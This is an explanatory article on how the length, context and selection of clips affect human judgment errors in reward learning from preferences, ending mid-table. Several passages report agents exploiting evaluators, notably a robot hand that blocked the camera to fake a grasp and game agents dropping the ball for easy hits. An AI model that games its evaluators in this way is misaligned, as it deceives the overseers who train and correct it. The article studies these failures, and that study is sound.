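# How the length and selection of evaluated segments affect human judgment errors

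## What evaluators see and how their judgments go wrong

Developers train and check AI systems largely by having people judge what the systems do. They use these judgments to train the next version or to decide whether the current one is fit to release. Evaluators rarely see everything a system does, because a simulated robot may practise for thousands of hours and the record of one job by a software agent can be too long to read in an afternoon. Instead, they see a segment, such as a couple of seconds of video or one sentence of a translation. The segment's length, what surrounds it and how it was selected all affect which mistakes evaluators make.

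*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) includes the instructions given to paid contractors for one of the simplest tasks of this kind. The contractors watched two short videos side by side, each showing a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and chose the better one. Under the instructions, the clip in which the robot's centre moves to the right wins, and height only breaks ties. A clip in which Hopper lurches to the right and nearly tips over therefore beats one in which it bounces upright on the spot. Contractors could also press a key for "tie" or "can't tell". They answered hundreds of questions like this, taking three to five seconds on average.

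The contractor here is the *evaluator*, the person who judges what a system did. Everything Hopper observed and did during its whole attempt is a *trajectory*. Each video showed only a *segment*, a stretch of consecutive observations and actions from a trajectory. A segment shown as video is a *clip*, and these clips lasted a second and a half. Choosing between two segments is a *preference comparison*. A segment can also be text, such as one sentence of a translated article.

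Christiano and colleagues told the contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". If the lurching Hopper fell just after the clip ended, the fall was not supposed to count, and the contractor could not have known about it.

### How comparisons train a reward model

One answer carries very little information. Several hundred of them are enough to train a *reward model*, a program (usually a neural network) that learns to predict how good people will find a piece of behaviour. It takes what the robot observed and did at each step and puts out a number, the predicted reward for that step. Add up the numbers over a segment and you have a total, R. The model then turns two totals into a prediction about the evaluator:

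P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry rule, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a 1952 paper on ranking things from paired comparisons. The probability of preferring A is the logistic function of A's summed reward minus the alternative's. Equal totals give 50%, a difference of 0.2 gives 55%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance of winning.

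Training uses the rule in reverse, to infer rewards from evaluators' choices. The program starts with more or less arbitrary rewards, predicts each collected answer, and receives a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the evaluator's choice. If it gave A 88%, the penalty is 0.13 when the evaluator picked A and 2.13 when the evaluator picked B. Adjusting the network to reduce the total penalty raises the rewards for whatever tends to appear in winning segments. A tie counts half for each side, and Christiano and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" answers. Meanwhile, the robot practises collecting as much predicted reward as it can, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

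One of the formula's two unstated assumptions is that the evaluator scores a segment only by the sum of its rewards, called the partial return. People may instead be judging something closer to regret, which is how far the decisions fell short of the best available ones.

The other assumption is that evaluators never get tired or lose track of what they are watching. If robot A earns 0.01 more reward per step than robot B, the gap over 20 steps is 0.2, and evaluators should pick A 55% of the time. Over 200 steps the gap is 2, and they should pick A 88% of the time. By that logic, it is always best to show people the whole trajectory. Christiano and colleagues do allow for some human error. Their model treats 10% of answers as random, so it predicts at most 95% agreement on even the most lopsided pair. But that 10% would be the same for a one-second clip and a ten-minute film.

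### Length, context and selection

The designer of a comparison task has to decide how long the judged segment is, how much else to show with it, and which segments to show. These choices are easy to confuse, so we will take one attempt by Hopper and change them one at a time.

Suppose the attempt lasts a minute. Hopper lunges to the right at second 12 and falls over just after second 14. At first, the evaluator sees and judges only seconds 12 to 14, a segment chosen at random.

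If only the length changes, the evaluator judges seconds 12 to 16, including the fall. If only the context changes, the evaluator still judges seconds 12 to 14, but the video continues to second 16 with the last part greyed out as background. The evaluator then knows what the lunge led to but is not asked to judge the fall. If only the selection changes, the clip is still two seconds long with no added context, but a program chooses it instead of a random draw. The program selects the segment where its prediction of the evaluator's judgment is least certain. Here that is seconds 30 to 32, when Hopper is lying on the ground twitching, so the evaluator never sees the lunge.

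In practice, longer clips nearly always include more context. If people judge longer clips more accurately, it might be because they have more behaviour to judge or because the added context helps them understand the rest of the clip. An experiment that lengthens clips without separating these two effects can't show which is responsible.

*Context truncation* means showing a segment with some or all of its context removed. Showing more restores context but can cause *evaluator overload*, the loss of accuracy or consistency when there is too much to watch, read or remember. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, noted that asking an expert to watch long demonstrations makes ranking mistakes more likely. To limit fatigue, their own method showed the user only one new demonstration per round. This halved the viewing, but the user had to rank each new demonstration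 against their memory of the best earlier one.

The *selection rule* is the procedure or party that decides which segments an evaluator sees. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) calls the technical version of this "query selection" and describes it as a decision the learning agent makes. A researcher or a company with a product to sell can also choose the segments.

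The selection of segments can affect how often an evaluator errs, even when the evaluator's skill stays the same. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag showed this in *Interactive Robot Education*, using a small grid world and a *simulated evaluator*, a program that answers in place of a person. They held the evaluator's reliability fixed and varied how unreliable the learning agent assumed it to be. When the agent assumed a less reliable evaluator, it learned more slowly and so kept offering less informative pairs, and the evaluator got more of them wrong. The experiment involved no humans, but people would probably be affected too, because two hopeless attempts are hard to rank.

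### Random and systematic error

Evaluators make *random errors* when they blink, press the wrong arrow key, or guess because the clips look alike. Over many judgments, these errors favour A about as often as B, so averaging reduces them. *Systematic errors* lean in one direction, so they remain however many judgments you average.

Suppose A really is better than B. In one version of the task the clips show everything that matters but the evaluators are careless, so each of them independently has a 70% chance of picking A. In the other version the evaluators are careful, but clip B ends just before Hopper falls, so B looks better and each evaluator has only a 30% chance of picking A. Collect some labels and go with the majority:

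| Labels collected | Majority is right, careless evaluators | Majority is right, fall cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

Ten extra labels help a lot in the middle column but do harm in the right-hand column, where they make a probable mistake nearly certain.

A reward model trained on these judgments reproduces their errors. If 70% of answers favour A, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead of B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 70% favour B, it puts B ahead by the same amount. More data makes either estimate more precise, but fitting does not reveal whether the majority is right. Careless answers shrink the gap (perfectly careful people might have produced a gap of 2), but the order stays correct as long as people are right more often than not. When the clip ends before the fall, the order is wrong, and a robot trained on that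 model learns to lunge and fall.

Akrour and colleagues observed a random error, this time with a real robot and a real expert (one of themselves). In one of five runs, the expert's third answer favoured an attempt that had spent much less time at the goal. The robot's estimate of what the expert wanted quickly shifted toward having nothing in sight, and its behaviour got worse. One more round of feedback corrected it, as we would expect with random error, though this is a single case from a very easy task.

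OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a well-known case of systematic error. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to block the camera's view of it with its hand, which looked on screen just like a successful grasp. More evaluators watching through the same camera would have been fooled in the same way. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, rather than by adding evaluators. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the general point that a training method can overcome noise by sampling enough answers, but if people are systematically wrong about a question, the method has to ask different ones.

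Training also tends to make misleading clips more common. At first, perhaps one clip in fifty hides a fall. Once the reward model has learned to score lunges highly, the robot lunges all the time, and most clips mislead people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, though the robot hand example fits it well.

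Context truncation and overload can each cause random or systematic error. Suppose the missing seconds would have favoured the left-hand robot as often as the right-hand one, and nothing in the clips hints at which. A hundred people looking at the same pair will all make the same mistake, but across thousands of pairs the mistakes go in both directions, and a reward model mostly averages them out. They don't average out when the missing part is correlated with something visible, as when fast lunges usually end in falls. Overload can also cause systematic error. An evaluator who is tired by a long video and remembers only the end will consistently favour whichever robot finished well.

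### From whole trajectories to short segments

Early work on learning from preferences showed evaluators the entire attempt. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a robot demonstrate a complete run, up to 2,000 steps in a maze, for an expert to rank against earlier runs. In *APRIL* (2012), they cut the number of rankings to a couple of dozen by choosing more carefully which run to demonstrate next. The "expert" in both papers' experiments was a simulated evaluator that preferred, for instance, whichever run came closer to the goal, so its attention couldn't lapse however long the run was. Akrour and colleagues already suspected that whole runs were an awkward unit to judge. They remarked that what an expert likes or dislikes might be a fragment of the run, and a single judgment of the whole doesn't identify which fragment.

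In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli switched to comparing pairs of short snippets that began from the same state. The snippets were 10 or 20 steps long in most of their test problems, and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in a bicycle-balancing task that lasted 30,000 steps. They argued that short pairs are "an intuitive and manageable object for experts to assess". That seems right, but their experiments could not test it because their expert was also simulated.

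Short snippets also made it necessary to choose where to start, a problem that whole trajectories had mostly avoided. From most positions, the bicycle goes into a spiral that no rider could recover from, and two snippets of this look much the same whoever is steering. So Wilson and colleagues started the bicycle only from nearly balanced positions. Akrour and colleagues noted that using whole trajectories removes the need to find interesting excerpts, but the expert has to watch them in full and may make more mistakes.

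Christiano and colleagues also used short segments, but did not require both segments in a comparison to start from the same state, because they did not assume they could reset the system to any state. One simulated Hopper robot might therefore start upright and the other already falling. They also had real people compare the segments, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the whole-trajectory studies with less than ten times as much human time.

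## Robots and Atari games judged from clips of one to two seconds

Christiano and colleagues kept every clip between one and two seconds long. Their agents learned eight simulated robot tasks and seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console whose games AI researchers use as tests. The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. The Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps.

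People answered 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, which took them between half an hour and five hours. Contractors did most of this work, and one of the researchers did the rest, on two of the robot tasks. The evaluators saw very little of what the agents did. An Atari agent practised for 50 million steps, and 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of them, about half of one percent.

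The contractors first received a one- or two-sentence description and a short guide to good and bad behaviour. For Atari, they also had to play the game themselves for five minutes, because the researchers thought short clips alone often wouldn't show what a game was about. The instructions asked them to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, how many lives it had left and what level it had reached. They could treat a clip that began just after the agent died as average play, but a clip that might contain even one frame of the death was "definitely bad", so moving the start by a fraction of a second could change the judgment from bad to average.

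The Atari instructions also asked contractors to press "can't tell" only when they were truly confused.

### How long it takes to judge a clip

Christiano and colleagues found longer clips significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. People took a while just to understand the situation in short clips, but for longer clips the time they needed rose roughly linearly with clip length. The researchers therefore tried to choose the shortest clip in that linear range.

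To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator watches two clips side by side and needs two seconds to work out what is happening, plus one second for each second of video.

| Clip length | Time per answer | Answers per hour | Length of behaviour compared per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 2 s | 1,800 | almost none |
| 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 1,440 | 12 min |
| 1.5 s | 3.5 s | 1,029 | 26 min |
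| 6 s | 8 s | 450 | 45 min |
| 30 s | 32 s | 112 | 56 min |

In the table, shortening a clip from 1.5 seconds to half a second removes two thirds of the behaviour but saves less than a third of the time needed to judge it. Lengthening clips from six seconds to thirty reduces the number of answers by three quarters and increases the total footage judged by only a quarter.

The best clip length depends on how much more an answer about a longer clip improves the reward model. If doubling the length makes each answer 1.5 times as useful, usefulness per clip rises by half and usefulness per frame falls by a quarter, which is the pattern Christiano and colleagues reported. Going from 1.5 to 3 seconds is then barely worthwhile, because the time per answer grows by a factor of 1.43, but going from 3 to 6 seconds isn't, because the time grows by a factor of 1.6.

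In the example, unlike in real evaluation, time rises linearly with clip length however short the clip is, so there is no "shortest clip in the linear range". With real evaluators, shortening the clip presumably stops saving time at some point, because they replay it or puzzle over it. The contractors averaged three to five seconds per answer, which suggests that even at the chosen length they spent roughly half their time, or more, on something other than a first viewing.

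"Helpful" in this finding means helpful for training, and longer clips could help training without changing evaluators' accuracy. One answer about a longer clip covers more moments, and two longer clips are less likely to tie, because in a game where points are rare, a pair of very short clips will often contain no points. Christiano and colleagues say longer Atari clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context than single frames, so accuracy may well have improved too. But they give no error rates, timings by length or list of the lengths they tried, so their finding is best read as practical advice from people who had watched a lot of clips.

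### Single frames

The only length comparison with published results is an extreme one, between clips and single frames. Christiano and colleagues retrained the robots from comparisons of single frames, using 700 labels and averaging five runs. Performance differed greatly from that of robots trained on clips, and they concluded that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to match clips. They ran this test only on the robot tasks because their Atari reward model needed several consecutive frames as input.

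A simulated evaluator supplied all the labels by adding up the true reward in each segment and picking the segment with the higher total. Confusion or missing context couldn't affect these labels, so the worse results with single frames must come from how little behaviour each label covered. The test is a rare case that separates the effect of length from that of context, but it can't show how well people judge when they have less to look at.

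People would probably have judged still pictures less accurately than a program, because the rewards in these tasks depend partly on speed, which a program can read directly but a person can't see in a single image. A contractor told to prefer the Hopper that moves to the right would have had to guess from its posture.

### Q\*bert and the errors people made

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colours while avoiding enemies and the edge. With a simulated evaluator, Christiano and colleagues' agent eventually played about as well as one trained on the game's own score, but with human evaluators it never learned to beat the first level. The researchers suggested that short clips of this game may be confusing and hard for people to judge.

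That explanation is a guess about a single training run. Across the Atari games, human labels often did slightly worse than simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues also attributed this to contractors making mistakes, disagreeing with one another, and working at uneven rates, which could bunch the labels around a narrow part of the game.

A follow-up experiment makes it seem less likely that clip length alone explains the Q\*bert result. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used the same 1.7-second clips and again told contractors to judge only what they saw, but this time the agent began by imitating recordings of an expert player. Human labels were clearly worse than simulated ones in three games, none of them Q\*bert. The expert recordings and a different learning algorithm may have made up for poor labels, but short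 clips did not prevent the agent from learning the game.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested reward models for Q\*bert by adding up their predicted rewards over stretches of play and comparing the totals with the real score. Over 25 steps, the model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions that the model trained on simulated labels caught, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps, a little more than a minute of play, both models tracked the score well. Only the length of play used for the check had changed, since the people had watched 1.7-second clips throughout. This looks like random error, with small misjudgments in both directions cancelling out over longer stretches.

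Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which implies a mistake rate of 5% on even the easiest pairs. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% in their experiments with people. When they added mistakes to simulated labels, rates that high made little difference in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and few comparisons are informative even without mistakes.

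Other errors were systematic. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about the agent hitting the ball than about it scoring. The resulting reward model sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to people wanting something different from what the game rewards. Clip length may have contributed, since a 1.7-second clip can more easily show a hit than both the hit and the resulting point.

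Evaluators also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference trapped agents in repetitive, unproductive behaviour, although the researchers had expected it to help in games that need a lot of exploration. Someone watching a 1.7-second clip can't tell whether the agent has already gone that way many times.

### Information that a longer clip would not supply

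Some information is missing from a clip regardless of when it starts or stops. In OpenAI's account of the same research, a robot hand only seemed to grasp an object because evaluators couldn't judge depth from the camera angle. Ten seconds of video from that angle would have given them no more depth information than two. A longer clip might have shown that the grasp was false, but only if the hand rose without the object. OpenAI provided the missing depth information by adding white lines to the scene.

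The pendulum task in Christiano and colleagues' experiments also had a camera problem, but it did less harm. The pendulum sometimes went off the side of the screen, and contractors were told in their instructions to expect many "can't tell" answers. Those answers were not used to train the reward model, so the missing view reduced the number of labels without producing wrong ones. Evaluators watching the robot hand had no reason to answer "can't tell", because nothing on the screen looked missing.

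People also can't see motor force in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty that the standard versions of these robot tasks apply when the motors push too hard. Anyone who wanted a robot that moves gently would need to show evaluators a force reading as well as the video.

### Clip lengths since 2017

Four years later, Zhang and colleagues called choosing the best length "challenging" in their survey. Shorter segments allow more detailed feedback, but people have to answer more often. Zhang and colleagues proposed letting evaluators adjust the length as they go, or letting the learning agent adjust it to get the level of detail it needs.

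*STAIR* (2025) still used very short clips. In one experiment, people compared clips of about one second, or 20 steps, from tasks that take 100 steps to complete. In another, they watched pairs of clips of about two seconds each and judged whether both came from the same stage of a task. The evaluators were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well and probably needed less time than a contractor to understand a clip. A length that suited them could therefore be too short for someone else.

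In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) judged that 50 steps were too few to assess Hopper's behaviour adequately, so they set the clip limit at 200. An attempt by Hopper can last 1,000 steps. Six of the study's eight participants rated Hopper clips. They watched one clip at a time, scored it on a scale of their own choosing, and could replay or skip clips.

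Their instructions to participants suggest why. The best behaviour was several hops in a row without a fall, and the next best was a single hop. People can tell these apart only if a clip is long enough to show two hops. The upper limit was set because reward-learning methods have more difficulty using much longer clips. A single score for 1,000 steps gives little information about which steps earned it. The limit of 200 was therefore a compromise between what people needed to see and what the algorithm could learn from.

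The 200-step limit is more than three times the number of steps in the longest robot clip that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. The clips are hard to compare in seconds, because Kharyal and colleagues don't give their length in seconds and the duration of a step varies between simulations. The Hopper clips also varied in length, because an attempt ended early if the robot fell. Short clips therefore usually showed bad attempts, and a participant could have rated many clips correctly from their length alone.

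Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high) on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Mental demand averaged 2.29. The first three participants didn't fill in the questionnaire because the researchers added it partway through the study. The low scores are some evidence that rating clips of this length for about an hour doesn't overload people. It's unclear from them whether longer clips would, since everyone worked under the same limit on clip length.

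No published experiment appears to have measured how often people misjudge the same robot or game behaviour at several clip lengths. This may be partly because the field does relatively little testing on people. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their inventors.

Three studies come close to testing how segment length affects human judgment errors. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) varied segments from 1 to 20 steps. Longer segments improved learning a lot under some conditions and not at all under others. But the preferences were simulated with a formula, so the experiment couldn't measure the time people need to understand a scene or the attention they lose in a long one.

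*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) involved real people but varied the pace of a game instead of the length of a clip. Participants rated their comfort at 5.4 out of 7 when the game moved every 1.5 seconds, 4.9 at one second and 3.9 at half a second. Of those who saw the slowest version, 64% expected to label less accurately if it sped up to one move per second. These predictions may be wrong, but they fit the idea that evaluators need a minimum amount of time to take in a scene. Participants put the comfortable range at 1.5 to 3 seconds.

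*RoboGaze* (2026), which tests software for finding errors in AI-generated videos of robots, used much longer clips. Two trained annotators independently marked the failures in each of 914 videos lasting 5 to 149 seconds. Many failures were brief, such as a hand passing through a cup for less than a second. The annotators' overall agreement on whether a video contained any failure was 0.74, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

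An overall figure can't show whether people missed more in the long videos, though a flaw lasting half a second is probably easier to miss in two minutes of video than in ten seconds. Comparing the short videos with the long ones wouldn't isolate the effect of length either, because the long ones may contain subtler failures or harder tasks. Isolating it would require cutting the same videos to several lengths and checking the annotators' answers against failures whose locations were already known.

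## What people infer beyond the end of a clip

A clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall may end before the crash, but most people watching will know what comes next. Christiano and colleagues asked their contractors to ignore such knowledge and judge only what they saw. The formula that turns the contractors' answers into rewards assumes that they succeed.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues questioned the assumption. They proposed that people judge how good the decisions in a segment were, which depends partly on what those decisions lead to later, and tested the idea on real people.

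### Partial return and regret

You get partial return by adding up the rewards within a segment. For regret, the shortfall from the best available decisions, you also need the *value* of a state, which is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on if it always makes the best decision. When every action has a predictable result, the formula is:

regret = value of the start state − (reward in the segment + value of the end state)

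The start value is the best total the agent could have achieved when the segment began. The part in brackets is the best total it can still achieve when the segment ends, including what it has already collected. Regret is the difference between the two, or how much the agent's decisions lowered the best total it could achieve. It is zero for perfect play and never negative.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a wall. Suppose a crash loses 50 points and a scrape loses 1. Clip A begins with the car at a safe distance and ends when it is too late to avoid a crash. Clip B begins with the car so close to the wall that a scrape is the best possible outcome, and ends with the car scraped but safe.

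| | Start value | Reward in clip | End value | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A (crash about to happen) | 0 | 0 | −50 | 0 | 0 − (0 − 50) = 50 |
| Clip B (escape with a scrape) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

If people judge by partial return, A leads by one point, and the Bradley–Terry rule predicts they will pick it 73% of the time. If they judge by regret, B leads by 50 points, and they will pick it almost every time. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers prefer B.

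With one more second of video, clip A would include the crash, its partial return would drop to −50, and the two measures would agree. More generally, when actions have predictable results, the measures can disagree on segments that start from the same state only if at least one segment stops before the task is over.

Partial return and regret can disagree even without a crash. Suppose a van loses one point per move until it reaches its destination. Two moves towards the destination and two moves away from it both have a partial return of −2. But the moves towards it have zero regret, while the moves away have a regret of 4, because the van wastes two moves and needs two more to undo them.

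A bad decision can have a high partial return through luck, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. For tasks that involve chance, Knox and colleagues therefore compare the value of each state with the total return the agent could expect, on average, after the action it chose. By this measure, buying a winning ticket has the same regret as buying a losing one.

### The delivery experiment

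To see which measure describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and taught them a delivery game. A van moves around a 10 by 10 grid. It earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ends the game. Each move subtracts a point, or two on brick, while coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. The instructions gave these points as dollar amounts, and participants drove the van before judging anything.

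Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, mostly three moves long. Because the researchers had set the rewards and taught them to every participant, they could calculate each segment's partial return and regret and check which predicted the answers.

The researchers kept data from only 50 people, after excluding 58 who failed a test of whether they understood the game and 35 who at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 1,812 preferences therefore come from people who were paying attention, and they exclude the study's most obvious human errors.

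The most direct evidence comes from pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return. In these pairs, people tended to favour the segment in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If people cared only about partial return, the change in the van's position should not have affected their answers.

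Knox and colleagues also estimated how much weight people put on each part of the regret formula, setting the weight on reward within the segment to 1:

| | Start value | Reward in segment | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people judged by partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| If people judged by regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| What people did | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People weighted the van's final position almost as heavily as the regret formula does, but gave its starting position only about half the weight they should have. Suppose two vans both drive perfectly for three moves, but one starts and ends in positions worth 10 points more. Both have zero regret and the same partial return, so neither measure favours either van. With the fitted weights, people would still pick the van with the better starting position about 80% of the time. If this holds more widely, when a clip begins can bias judgments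 towards agents that were already doing well.

Neither measure predicted individual answers very well. The researchers scored each by the average of the minus-logarithm penalty used to train a reward model. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62, roughly equivalent to giving the answer people chose a probability of 54%, and regret scored 0.57, roughly equivalent to 56%. The fitted weights did a little better, at 0.55. The researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree, which made the test harder than a random sample would have been. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did with their 10%, did not improve the fit of any of the three.

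Participants had driven the van on the same map, so they knew what lay beyond the end of a segment. A contractor watching an unfamiliar robot for a second and a half knows much less about what comes next, and may judge the segment by its partial return or guess less accurately.

### Why no fixed length is always enough

Making segments longer doesn't always solve the problem of their ending too early when people judge by partial return. Knox and colleagues prove that for any fixed segment length, there is some task in which these people's preferences don't reveal the best way to behave, even if they never make a mistake and compare every possible pair of segments.

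The proof constructs such a task. In a simple version, an agent stands at a junction. It can leave through a trapdoor, which ends the task with a 10-point penalty, or walk down a corridor to an exit two moves away, which has no penalty. Evaluators see segments of one move.

If the agent loses 4 points per move, it loses 8 in the corridor and should walk. If it loses 6 per move, it loses 12 in the corridor and should take the trapdoor, which loses only 10. An evaluator who compares single moves by partial return will give the same answers in both cases, because losing 4 or 6 points is always better than losing 10. A program learning from those answers can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't learn what the agent should do at the junction.

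Segments of two moves would solve this particular problem, but it returns if the corridor is three moves long and each move loses either 3.2 or 3.5 points. The whole corridor then loses 9.6 or 10.5 points, just under or just over the 10 lost through the trapdoor, while any two moves lose at most 7. The same problem arises for any segment length if the corridor is one move longer than the segment.

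An evaluator who judges by regret doesn't have this problem, even with single moves. When the penalty per move is 4, entering the corridor has zero regret and the trapdoor has a regret of 2. When the penalty is 6, these values are reversed. The evaluator has worked out what happens after the segment ends, which supplies the information the segment lacks. Knox and colleagues prove that error-free regret preferences over every possible pair of segments always reveal the best behaviour. But to give these preferences, the evaluator must already know the best behaviour, at least well enough to recognise it.

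The proof against partial return also may not hold if people make errors. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, people would prefer a 4-point move to the trapdoor 99.8% of the time and a 6-point move 98.2% of the time, and with enough answers a program could detect the difference. This works only if people's errors follow the rule exactly. Knox and colleagues call relying on it "an undesirable crutch", which seems fair given how loosely the rule fitted their own participants' choices.

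Random errors don't fix a related weakness. Adding the same number to the reward for every step raises the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so people's preferences don't change. But the best behaviour can change completely. For example, if a van that used to lose a point per move now gains one, it earns the most reward by never arriving.

This happened with the human data. Knox and colleagues scored the trained agents on a scale where random driving gets 0 and perfect driving gets 1. The partial-return method scored −12.7 without some extra pairs they had collected specifically to help it, and the regret method scored 0.999 without those pairs.

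With the extra pairs, the two methods performed much more similarly. The researchers divided the preferences into training sets of various sizes, and both methods always learned to drive nearly perfectly from sets of about 180 answers or more. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret method succeeded more often. It also tended to do better when the researchers applied the learned rewards to 100 new maps, where partial return failed about twice as often at some training-set sizes. So a wrong assumption about what people are judging usually meant that more answers were needed, but it didn't always ruin the result.

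The drawback of the regret method is that the program has to work out the best behaviour for every set of rewards it considers. Knox and colleagues used an approximation on their small grid, and doing the same for a complicated robot would be much harder.

### When a guess about the future is an error

Whether evaluators should consider what might happen after a clip ends depends on what they were asked. Under Christiano and colleagues' instructions, it is an error to mark clip A down for a crash that nobody saw, but an evaluator asked which car is being driven better should take the crash into account.

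People who agree on what they are being asked can still expect different things to happen after a clip ends. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) model an evaluator who adds the rewards in a segment to the reward they expect afterwards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model and puts the difference between two segments' totals into the usual logistic formula.

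In the car example, an evaluator who is sure the car will crash scores clip A at −50 and clip B at −1, and picks B. An evaluator who believes the car has superb brakes scores A at 0 and picks it 73% of the time. Both want to avoid damage to the car. The preference switches when the evaluator puts the chance of a crash at 2%, because 2% of 50 points equals the 1 point lost to the scrape. A small misunderstanding about the brakes is therefore enough to reverse the preference, and if most evaluators share it, the error is systematic.

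A correct guess about what happens after a clip ends can also cause errors if the program learning from people's answers assumes that they judge by partial return. The program then fits a reward to those answers using only what is in the clips. If evaluators favour clips that end near the goal because they expect the agent to reach it, the program may assign reward to simply being near the goal, and the agent may learn to stay there.

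This may be why evaluators in Pong seemed to care more about hitting the ball than about scoring. They may have expected a hit to lead to a point. Marklund and Van Roy show that, under their model of how people choose, a program that accounts for such expectations can infer what people want regardless of what they believe about the future.

It is less clear what evaluators should assume about the agent. Regret compares each decision with the best possible play, on the assumption that the agent will also play perfectly afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that this assumption can be dangerous. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on human judgments.) They imagine a car choosing between a short road along a cliff edge and a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for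 a flawless driver, but if the car sometimes drifts out of its lane, an evaluator who rewards that choice is teaching it to take a road where it could go off the cliff.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that evaluators should have in mind the best agent that training on their answers could produce. That agent may be much better than the one in the clip but still far from perfect. This standard is sensible, but evaluators have no obvious way of knowing how good the agent will be.

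They tested the idea with simulated evaluators on a small grid with cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the evaluator either knew how often or wrongly assumed that it never did. The agent usually scored slightly higher when the evaluator knew. When half of its moves were random, it scored −7.4 with the informed evaluator and −8.5 with the mistaken one. At 30%, the scores were −3.7 and −4.1. At 10%, however, the agent did better with the mistaken evaluator, scoring 3.1 instead of 1.5.

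Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their judgments of it. They randomly assigned 259 participants to three groups. Before judging any clips, one group watched a simulated self-driving car obey the rules and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but in one the car took a quicker and riskier option, such as overtaking a slow vehicle, and in the other it stayed back.

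After attention checks and random removals to equalize group sizes, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would prefer more cautious driving than one from the safe-car group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

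Everyone saw the same clips, so the difference must have come from what participants had in mind when they watched them. That may have been beliefs about the car's ability, but watching a crash could also make someone more careful about driving in general. In written comments after the crash video, participants rated the car as less capable, which supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out the other one. The analysis also used only answers that participants said they were extremely confident about, so the size of the effect across all answers is unclear.

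### Changing the evaluator to fit the formula

Knox and colleagues looked for a formula that better matched people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change the answers. They used the delivery game again to test whether they could push participants towards partial return or regret.

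In the first experiment, the researchers displayed a number next to each segment, either its score so far (the partial return) or its "opportunity cost" (the regret), without telling participants to use it. In the second, they trained participants to calculate one of these quantities and base their choices on it, with practice questions and feedback. The partial-return group learned not to pick a path just because the van "might achieve a higher score in the future". In the third, participants received the same training but then judged segments from an unfamiliar game about a spaceship. The fourth experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

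The table gives the share of answers that matched each measure, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
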